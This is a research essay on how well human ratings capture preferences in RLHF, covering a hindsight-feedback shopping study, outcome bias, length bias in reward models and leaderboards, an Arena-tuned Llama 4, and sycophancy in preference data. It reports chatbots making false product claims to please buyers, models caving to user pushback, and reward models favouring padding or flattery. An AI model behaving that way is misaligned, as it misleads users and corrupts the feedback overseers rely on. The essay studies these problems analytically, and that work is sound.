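The human study compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and one on partial hindsight. Both had learned from simulated customers, and the people in this study only tested them. The researchers recruited 200 participants online, and ten people tried each chatbot in each of ten shopping scenarios.

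Each participant saw a list of products and a requirement, such as "must have 8K resolution." They could ask the chatbot about the feature or the price, and received answers the model had generated in advance. After deciding whether to buy, they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Only the buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The researchers used the returns to calculate a regret rate.

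| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Users initially rated the two chatbots about equally. Their first ratings of the ordinarily trained chatbot did not correlate significantly with how well they had done, but their first ratings of the hindsight-trained one did. After users saw the outcome, their ratings of the ordinarily trained chatbot fell by more than a point, while their ratings of the other did not fall.

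The average drop understates how strongly some people reacted, because many participants had no bad news to react to. A wrong purchase always scores −1 and everything else scores between 0 and 1, so we can use the mean and spread of the utility scores to work out a range for the share of users who made a wrong purchase. That share is between 47% and 52% for the ordinarily trained chatbot and between 6% and 15% for the hindsight-trained one. If only the users with wrong purchases changed their ratings, they lowered them by about two points out of a possible four.

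This is the clearest case so far of people taking back their approval. The same people judged the same conversation before and after learning one new fact. Their ratings were consistent with their returns, whereas people constructing a preference on the spot might well have answered two such different questions inconsistently. Being asked twice can't explain the drop, since users of the hindsight-trained chatbot also rated it twice.

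However, regret reflects more than having been misled. At most 15% of the people who bought from the hindsight-trained chatbot can have got a product that lacked the feature, yet the regret rate was 23%. Some people apparently returned products that had the feature, perhaps because of the price.

### Bad advice or bad luck

Another possibility is that users marked the chatbot down simply because things had gone badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students a series of medical decisions and their results. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

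Across all the matched cases, students rated decisions 0.70 higher when the results were good. The researchers had asked them to judge the quality of the thinking, and the students knew the same odds as the physician. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers asked eight students whether results ought to count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

This finding has replicated well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending, and found that ratings differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations between endings. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, found average ratings of 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death, even though the operation was less risky in the fatal version (a 2% death rate, compared with 8%). Professional experience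 doesn't remove the bias. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 doctors who supervise trainees scored diagnostic decisions at 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly.

Outcome bias is therefore large enough to produce a drop like the shoppers' drop in ratings, which was about 0.85 standard deviations. I don't think the size of the effect settles the question, though, because the answer depends on whether people learned something about the advice from the result.

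Baron and Hershey designed their cases so that the outcome gave judges no new information about the decision. The judges already knew everything relevant that the physician knew, and one patient's death doesn't change the odds. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are fair evidence when the decision maker knew more than the judge, especially if the decision maker has a motive to deceive. The shopping chatbot fits that description because it had product details that users lacked, and its training had rewarded it for pleasing customers. A user who is told that a television has 8K and then learns that it doesn't has a good reason to lower the rating. We know the chatbot made false claims because Liang and colleagues counted them in *Machine Bullshit*.

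So outcome bias can't explain the whole drop in ratings, but it may have made it bigger. Measuring its share would require users whom the chatbot honestly told that the resolution was unknown, and who bought the product anyway and got the wrong one. If they lowered their ratings too, they would be blaming the chatbot for bad luck. Too few of the hindsight-trained chatbot's users ended up with the wrong product to provide this comparison.

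Outcome bias is also less of a problem for training than for judging a single decision. Training draws on thousands of conversations, so good and bad luck should mostly cancel out, and advice that usually works will tend to score well. But if raters punished bad luck more than they rewarded good luck, a model trained on their ratings could become too cautious to recommend anything uncertain.

### A requirement the shoppers did not choose

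The harder objection is that the researchers supplied the preference that the chatbot is supposed to have betrayed. Participants required 8K resolution because the instructions told them to, much as Wen's raters aimed for correct verdicts because they were paid for them. Someone who has just read that a television must have 8K, and then reads that this one doesn't, has little reason to approve of it. The study shows that people withdraw approval when they learn that advice failed a fixed requirement, but it can't show how often real shoppers have such a requirement.

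Liang and colleagues also assume in their proof that each user has a fixed set of preferences, which the conversation cannot change. They show that as raters see further into the future, their choices come arbitrarily close to those of someone who has seen every consequence. The proof therefore applies to a chatbot that distorts what people believe about a television, but not to one that changes what they want from it.

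Suppose a customer who has never thought about resolution asks a chatbot for a good living-room television. The chatbot praises 8K, the customer decides they need it, and the chatbot sells them an expensive 8K television. The customer later finds that the television is as described and gives a high hindsight rating. Hindsight feedback would reward the sale, but this kind of hindsight doesn't reveal whether the customer had any use for 8K, and so whether they are better off.

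The utility score also treats a television without 8K as worse than no television, however cheap it is. Real buyers would have to decide for themselves how many dollars the feature is worth, and some might be glad to keep B and the $428 they saved by not buying C. People in the gambling experiments answered that sort of question differently depending on how the researchers asked it. The participants here didn't have to live with such a trade-off, since they received $1.10 for about five minutes' work and no television, and choosing to return one cost them nothing.

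Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, studied later ratings without assigning anyone a requirement. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate their own conversations with chatbots over two weeks. When they later opened an email that seemed related to one of these conversations, the extension asked them to rate that conversation again. This produced 71 pairs of ratings, an average of 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 pairs, falling in 32. One participant had relied on the chatbot when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed.

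Ratings moved in the same direction as in the shopping study, but the evidence is weak. Most of the conversations were about homework, and a related email doesn't mean that the user had acted on the advice or seen the outcome. Of the five qualities with reported changes, only trust changed significantly (p = 0.045), and that result would not pass a standard correction for testing five qualities. One participant instead raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the topic.

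The study also had no comparison group to show the effect of repeated questioning by itself, which may have influenced participants. One participant said that the surveys had made them more aware of how readily the chatbot affirmed them, and concluded that they "shouldn't take every feedback too high." That participant became more critical at least partly because of the repeated surveys.

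## Longer answers that score higher

Length bias is the tendency of raters or reward models to score longer answers higher when the extra length adds nothing of value, so anyone who claims to have found it must first decide what counts as value. In the earlier cases, an answer could fail a test that didn't depend on anyone's approval, such as whether a program worked. There is no such test for length, because whether a 400-word answer is too long depends on what the reader wanted from it.

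### Training with a reward for length alone

Researchers noticed early on that RLHF made answers longer, but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the apparent improvement was due to length. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO in three settings. In WebGPT, people had chosen between long answers to general questions. In Stack, the choices came from users' votes on answers to technical questions. In RLCD, a language model was used to produce deliberately better and worse replies, so no person chose between them.

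To separate length from everything else, the researchers sorted answers into groups of similar length, each 20 tokens wide, and compared rewards before and after training within each group. Any rise within a group had to come from something other than length. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when an answer reaches the target length $L$, which the researchers set above the starting model's average.

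| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after ordinary training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after ordinary training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

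The win rates are against the starting model, and language models judged the answers in place of people. These judges may favor length, which would inflate the win rates for both kinds of training. But that can't fully explain the results, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight answers from the starting model did worse than the answers from length-only training, even though it was longer on average. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty stopped the model from padding with repetition, so it reached the target length by writing more descriptively. Without the penalty, the win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%.

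So some of the added length probably carried content. The result is stronger evidence against the reward models, which were trained on tens of thousands of choices but hardly did better than a simple word count.

In WebGPT, people chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, 55.7% of the time. Yet the reward model's scores for different answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Its most confident predictions were also correlated with length, including the wrong ones. Length is an easy pattern to learn, and reward models trained on scrambled labels also rely on it.

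### Reward models that favor length more than people do

A chatbot may write too much because the reward model exaggerates the raters' preference for length, or because the raters themselves favor length that adds nothing. Early work often didn't separate these two causes. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on HH-RLHF and found that longer answers got higher scores. The paper concluded that this contradicts human intent, because length alone should not determine whether an answer is helpful. That is true, but the scores don't show how much length the raters wanted.

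In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), raters had chosen the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B matched their choice in 80.7% of those pairs, but in only 56.9% of the pairs where they had chosen the shorter answer. These figures imply that the reward model picked the longer answer in about 65% of all test pairs, roughly seven points more than the raters did.

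Zhao and colleagues corrected this by training a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then penalizing the reward model when its scores tracked that prediction. By the same calculation, the corrected reward model picked the longer answer roughly 57% of the time, close to the raters' rate. The method overcorrected a second reward model, built on Gemma2-9B, whose rate fell from about 69% to 54%, below the raters' rate.

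Ordinary pairs of answers can't show why raters chose the longer one, since longer answers often contain more information. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore made matched pairs. They took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each, making it longer while changing nothing else. GPT-4o then shortened the long version, so that both answers were its rewrites. Three people judged each pair. They could call a tie and had to explain their choice in writing.

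On these pairs, reward models scored the longer answer higher 60.1% of the time, but the majority of raters preferred it only 33.7% of the time.

Formatting gave a different result. Reward models preferred an answer rewritten as a list 89.5% of the time, and people did so about as often. In a sample of the reward models' training data, raters had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two contained one. If lists are overused, the reward models learned that preference from people and predicted it correctly.

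Developers have since tried to remove length bias from reward models, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, where an answer can get longer without becoming less correct. Each problem came with a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171, and a wordier version of the correct one at about 477. The oldest model did no better than chance at scoring the short correct answer above the wrong one, but it reliably scored the wordy correct answer above the wrong one, apparently because it was longer. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against wordiness, sometimes scored the short wrong answer above the long correct one.

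Language models used as judges also vary in whether they prefer longer answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five judges tested favored longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored concise ones. All five preferred complete answers to truncated ones in at least 88% of cases. Length bias therefore no longer has a single known direction, and a developer who subtracts a fixed amount for length may make a reward model worse.

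### Taking length out of the score

Evaluators who rank chatbots usually correct for length with a regression. AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Its developers originally didn't correct for length because people had shown a similar preference for longer answers. But model builders could exploit the judge's preference much further than they could probably have exploited people's. The baseline model's win rate against its own usual answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

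Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, modeled the judge's choices with three terms:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\big(\tfrac{\Delta\text{length}}{\text{sd}}\big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The first term is the difference in quality between the model and the baseline. The second grows with the difference in length between their answers, measured in standard deviations, but levels off when the difference is large. The third allows for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting all three, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

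With this correction, the range from concise to detailed answers narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%, and the correlation between the model ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Since the Arena votes had not been corrected for length, this suggests that the GPT-4 judge had given length more weight than people did, though people may still have given it some.

The Arena's operators then applied a similar correction to people's votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how they added style terms to the Bradley-Terry model, so that a difference in length can help explain a vote alongside the identities of the two models. They divided the difference in length by the combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one. They did the same for headers, bold text and lists.

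Length had a coefficient of 0.249, far above those for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). If two models were equally strong, a one-unit scaled difference in length would give the longer answer about 56% of the votes. When LMSYS controlled only for formatting, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, to 0.111. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so much of the apparent effect of lists seems to have come from length.

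Correcting for both changed the leaderboard considerably:

| Model | Rank from raw votes | Rank after style control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |

These estimates come from ordinary votes, not from an experiment that varied only length. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. If the regression attributes some of that improvement to length, the correction penalizes the model for showing its reasoning.

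Penalizing length during training changes what models learn, unlike correcting a leaderboard. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a leading reward model and subtracted points for every 100 tokens. Its answers became shorter, as intended. They also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions, although multiple-choice accuracy held steady. Training without the penalty caused neither the added confidence nor the loss of accuracy. The researchers reviewed 30 published methods for removing such biases and found that none came with enough reported evidence to rule out this kind of substitution of one bias for another.

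### What a 65% preference for length can mean

Suppose that raters compare pairs of equally accurate answers and choose the longer one 65% of the time. The fitted length effect is ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. The raters may have read both answers and valued the fuller explanation, or they may have skimmed both and taken length as a sign of care. The regression gives the same estimate in either case, and the correction removes all of it.

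Correcting for length can decide which model comes out ahead. Suppose a model with short answers would beat a wordier rival 60% of the time if their answers were equally long. That is an advantage of about 0.41 in log-odds, but the model loses 0.62 for being shorter, so it wins only about 45% of the actual votes. The correction brings its win rate back to 60%. This fixes a mistake if the raters were skimming, but if they valued the longer explanations, it promotes the model they liked less.

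Even if the preference for thoroughness is real, training can exaggerate it, as it did with compliments in the earlier illustration. At the same drift penalty (β = 0.1), a model that gave longer answers 20% of the time before training would give them more than 99% of the time after it.

Any correction for length depends on a view about what length is worth. Dubois and colleagues call length an "undesirable" influence on the judge. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, go further and define an unbiased reward model as one whose score would stay the same if only the length changed. They say in a footnote that the "true" causes of a preference are whatever the user of their method believes them to be. LMSYS similarly concedes that what counts as a confounder depends partly on interpretation.

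Zhao and colleagues, who built their own correction, doubt that the ideal correlation between length and preference is zero. They point out that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. More votes of the same kind would not settle this. Lamparth and colleagues explain that many different reward functions fit the same choices, and a feature that accompanies quality can look just like one that contributes to it.

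Fein and colleagues avoid part of the problem by allowing length to affect a reward model's scores, provided that wordiness never makes a wrong answer beat a right one. I think this is the most defensible target, but it needs an external standard of correctness. We can use it to identify a bad choice between two solutions to an equation, but not between a short and a long explanation that are both accurate.

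### The Llama 4 version that Meta tuned for the Arena

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. An experimental version reached second place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. The launch announcement advertised that version's score of 1417 and described it as an "experimental chat version," but the model people could download was a different one.

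The Arena's operators, by then called LMArena, responded that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons, changed their policy, and added the public version to the site. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the public version ranked 32nd by April 12.

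The drop from 2nd to 32nd may exaggerate the gap in scores, because neighboring models often differed only marginally, according to The Decoder. It also doesn't mean that the public model was the 32nd most capable. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked at its release, on an index of benchmark results. The two rankings cover different sets of models, so their places can't be compared directly, but they clearly measured different things.

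The versions also differed in more than length. A commenter on the newsletter thezvi quoted a remark that the winning answers seemed "absurdly obnoxious and bad" and joked that the way to win the Arena was to start by praising the user. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, LMArena, which runs the Arena, extended style control beyond length and formatting to the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounded.

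LMArena complained about disclosure, because voters had judged one model while the public received another. That would have been misleading even if every vote had been wise. The harsh comments about the winning answers are closer to a considered judgment, but they don't show that anyone changed their mind. The commenters had not necessarily voted, and they read the answers knowing that the model had been tuned to win votes. Nobody appears to have asked the original voters whether they still preferred those answers.

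### Padding, detail and second thoughts

Research on length has the same gap. There seem to be no published studies in which people judged long answers, then judged them again after taking more time, checking the content or using the advice. The shopping study did this for false claims about products, but a padded answer may contain nothing false to discover.

One plausible hypothesis is that people firmly reject padding but have no fixed view on how much detail is right. Experiments with language models as judges fit this quite well. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 compared different versions of its own answers. The original beat a version that repeated it three times and one filled with broad, unrelated details. It also beat a concise version, but lost to one with more relevant information. Some models in *Judging the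 Judges* also penalized filler while rewarding completeness.

These judges are language models, though. In an example from Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred a long discussion of whether a tweet was offensive, while people preferred a much shorter one.

The best evidence about people is the matched-pair experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues. Raters were asked to justify their choices in detail, which should have made them think harder than someone casting a quick vote, though it may also have favored whichever answer was easier to defend. The majority usually went against the longer answer, as the hypothesis predicts. But if people firmly rejected padding, the three raters should usually have all agreed, and they rarely did.

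The researchers scored each unanimous verdict as 1 and each two-to-one verdict as 2/3, so the lowest possible average was 66.7%. Length averaged 71.9%, the lowest of the five features they tested, which means the raters were unanimous on only about 14 of 89 pairs. Three raters choosing at random would average 75%, or about 71% if they also called ties at random. The raters leaned toward shorter answers overall, but they agreed about individual pairs no more than chance would predict.

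People's verdicts may have been divided partly because the longer answers added detail as well as padding. In the paper's example, a sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes much wordier, but it also gains a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day and two suitable activities. Some readers would welcome those details and others would find them a nuisance.

Raters who disagreed might each have had a stable preference, so their disagreement doesn't prove that their preferences were constructed on the spot. In the length study, no one judged more than three pairs or judged the same pair twice, so the results can't show whether individuals were consistent.

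When only one answer contained jargon, raters in the training data chose it 54.4% of the time, but people shown the matched pairs preferred it only about 21% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature makes people notice it. A preference constructed on the spot would shift in this way, although jargon in ordinary answers may also come with real expertise. Length correlated with people's choices about equally in both settings, which weakly suggests a more stable preference.

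A better test would show the same people several versions of an answer, some with extra words and others with extra facts, ask which they prefer, and ask again a week later. If the hypothesis is right, their judgments of the extra words should stay the same, while the amount of detail they prefer should depend on things like which version they saw first.

Length bias most clearly betrays a preference when the user has already stated one. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models often used more words than necessary even when told to be concise. If a user asks for a short answer and gets a long one, the answer goes against a stated preference, however the user rates it. Most questions come with no instruction about length, and for those, the evidence doesn't yet show that people have a preferred length.

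## Agreement with the user in preference data

Sycophancy is easier to identify than padding when the user has said something false, because an answer that agrees is then false too. It is harder to identify when the user describes a quarrel or shares a poem, since some agreement may be appropriate. Many researchers suspected that raters had taught models to be sycophantic by approving answers that agreed with the user. Several large collections of raters' choices are public, so researchers can check this.

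### The first search for a cause

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta assistants they tested. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

The researchers then looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the crowdworker's choice in 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model did.

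Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer was chosen, though not always the strongest. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance. Even an effect this small can matter, because training can turn a slight preference into consistent behavior, as in the earlier example of compliments. The regression also estimated a single overall effect for agreement, without separating cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong.

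Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions to isolate cases where the user was wrong, then had a simulated user state each one and ask for a comment. They compared three replies: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing endorsement, which they selected as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95% of the time, but this was an uneven comparison between a carefully selected piece of persuasion and a short correction. Explained corrections usually scored higher than the endorsement, though on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

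People also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconception, and the researchers didn't let them look anything up. They were much like Wen's readers, who accepted wrong answers because they couldn't recognize the errors. Their choices are therefore weak evidence of whether people like a chatbot to agree with them.

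Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. For example, a model repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem less often when the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, but more often during Claude 2's own reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before that training began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier stages had probably contributed.

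### When training increases agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a condition for when optimization increases agreement with a false claim. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that endorse the claim, and suppose the rest correct it. Using the same drift penalty β as before, the optimum changes that share by

$$p_{\text{trained}} - p = \frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,\big(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

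Here $m_{\text{agree}}$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the endorsing answers, $m_{\text{correct}}$ is the same average over the corrections, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. Agreement increases exactly when $m_{\text{agree}} > m_{\text{correct}}$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the starting model almost never endorses the claim, because there is little agreement for training to amplify.

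With a strong drift penalty, the condition reduces to whether endorsements have a higher average reward than corrections. With a weak penalty, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten endorsements score 0.5 and the tenth scores 2. Corrections have the higher average. At β = 1, training would reduce endorsements from 20% of answers to about 17%, but at β = 0.2 it would raise them to about 79%.

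The rewards come from raters' choices, so the next step is to work out which choices produce a higher average reward for endorsements. Only comparisons between an endorsement and a correction matter here. If $P$ is the probability that raters pick the endorsement in such a pair, the relevant quantity is

$$B = \text{average of } \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

across those pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, endorsements get the higher average reward exactly when $B$ is positive.

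$B$ can be negative even when most votes favor agreement. Suppose raters compare one endorsement with ten different corrections. They pick the endorsement 60% of the time against nine of the corrections, but only 1% of the time against an excellent tenth one. The endorsement wins about 54% of the votes, yet $B$ is about −0.09, so the corrections have the higher average reward.

The researchers tested the condition on factual questions that included a mistaken suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. Endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. A different model then answered the same prompts several times, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring answer to each. As they increased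 the number of attempts, agreement with the user became more common on the prompts where endorsements had scored higher and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

The experiment confirms how amplification works once a reward model favors agreement, but it is weaker evidence about where the bias comes from because it involved no raters. The paper treats a biased reward as evidence of biased human choices, but reward models exaggerated people's preference for length and may do the same for agreement. The reward models also favored the correction on most of the prompts.

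### What raters chose in three datasets

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined the choices directly and counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or resistance. In one example, a user's landlord has ignored black mold for six months, and the user plans to ruin his ratings using several fake accounts. A good answer can sympathize with the user's anger and still object to the plan.

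The study drew on HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and a newer dataset, Community Alignment, in which people in five countries chose among four answers. Community Alignment's creators designed it to study diverse values, and three of them also worked on this study. The study used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to assess whether each user's claims were valid and to rate every answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 299 examples, the method's classification of answers as sycophantic or not matched the majority view of three researchers 92% of the time.

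Preferred answers were more agreeable on average, but the difference was small, and ties were the most common result:

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties explain part of the difference between datasets. If we exclude them, raters picked the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but about 52% of the time in Community Alignment. If raters in Community Alignment had also picked it 59% of the time, the gap there would have been about 5 points, still only half as large as in HH-RLHF.

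The gap also depended on what the user had claimed:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the agreement that raters rewarded was warranted. Preferred answers contained inappropriate agreement only slightly more often than the alternatives, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They also contained less unwarranted pushback. The difference was 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena, so voters there penalized unwarranted pushback about twice as strongly as they rewarded inappropriate agreement.

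Reasonable choices by raters could still produce a sycophantic model. If most of the claims in a dataset are valid, raters will often be right to prefer the answer that agrees with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could learn from this that agreement is generally preferred, and so agree with users who are wrong. They did not train a model on these choices to test this.

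The most striking contrast, between +23.4 and −2.3 for invalid moral claims, should be interpreted with some caution. Gemini decided which moral claims were invalid, and the researchers report only that each group contained more than 100 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, half of them ties, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way. The difference between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment would probably still be too large to attribute to sampling error, but the one between HH-RLHF and Community Alignment would not.

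### Different people or different questions

Arena voters and Community Alignment annotators may simply be different people who saw different examples. Community Alignment has many more conversations about how users see themselves (37%, compared with 10% in Chatbot Arena), and Chatbot Arena has more users who signal they don't want to be contradicted. But the mix of topics can't explain the whole difference, because the two datasets also differ within the same kind of claim. Language doesn't explain it either, because the overall gap was only 0.7 points in the English part of Community Alignment.

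Annotators in the United States leaned toward agreeing with the user by 10.1 points when the user's factual claim was false, but against it by 14.2 points when a claim about the user's own character or abilities was contested. These groups are small, and the first includes only about 125 choices. Still, the results suggest that an average near zero can hide preferences in both directions.

The other explanation is that people were given different tasks for each dataset. Arena voters ask their own questions and pick whichever answer they like. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF played the part of a user and looked for the more helpful reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people working on Community Alignment may have judged answers with values more explicitly in mind.

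*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that raters may favor answers that match their own beliefs. If so, the bias toward agreement should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Chatbot Arena voters do both, and they are more likely than crowdworkers playing a part to write something they really believe. As the stakes of the user's claim went from low to high, the agreeability gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. People may want more support when the problem is their own and more care when judging advice for an imaginary user.

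Even so, Arena voters' preference for agreement depended on the situation. When users made an invalid claim but signaled that they were open to criticism, the preferred answer was slightly less agreeable than the other, by 3.5 points.

If the difference comes from the people, each group might have a stable preference, and a developer would have to decide whose preference to train on. If it comes from the task, the same person might reward validation as an Arena voter and penalize it as a Community Alignment annotator, as the constructed-preference account predicts. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to give the same people the same answers under both sets of instructions, much as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues varied only the question in their driving game. The three chatbot datasets differ in their people, examples and instructions all at once.

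### Sycophancy before preference training

A model can't have learned a behavior from raters' choices if it already behaved that way before it was trained on them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training: after pretraining on ordinary text, after instruction tuning on examples of good answers, and after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

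They used three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user argues against it. The Perez benchmark measures how often a model sides with an opinion the user has stated, and ELEPHANT covers social behavior such as emotional validation and avoiding direct advice. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy:

| Benchmark | Model | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
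|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

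In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. Three of those four increases were in OLMo 3, so the effect may depend heavily on the training recipe.

The 92% figure somewhat understates the effect of preference training, because a model that sided with users only as often as chance would score 50% on the Perez benchmark, not zero. Measured from 50%, Tülu 3 had about 83% of its eventual sycophancy before preference training. The preference stage also accounts for more than a third of the model's total rise in sycophancy after pretraining.

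Yang and colleagues also identified a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponded to siding with the user, then measured how strongly different training examples activated it. Instruction data activated it about as strongly as preference data, and there were 7 to 43 times as many instruction examples. But some of the highest-scoring data consisted of mathematics problems about people such as "Mr. Johnson," who takes his children to the pool, so the direction may partly reflect a friendly tone or named characters. In all three model families, preferred answers activated the direction more than rejected ones, so the preference data did push toward sycophancy, even if it wasn't the main source.

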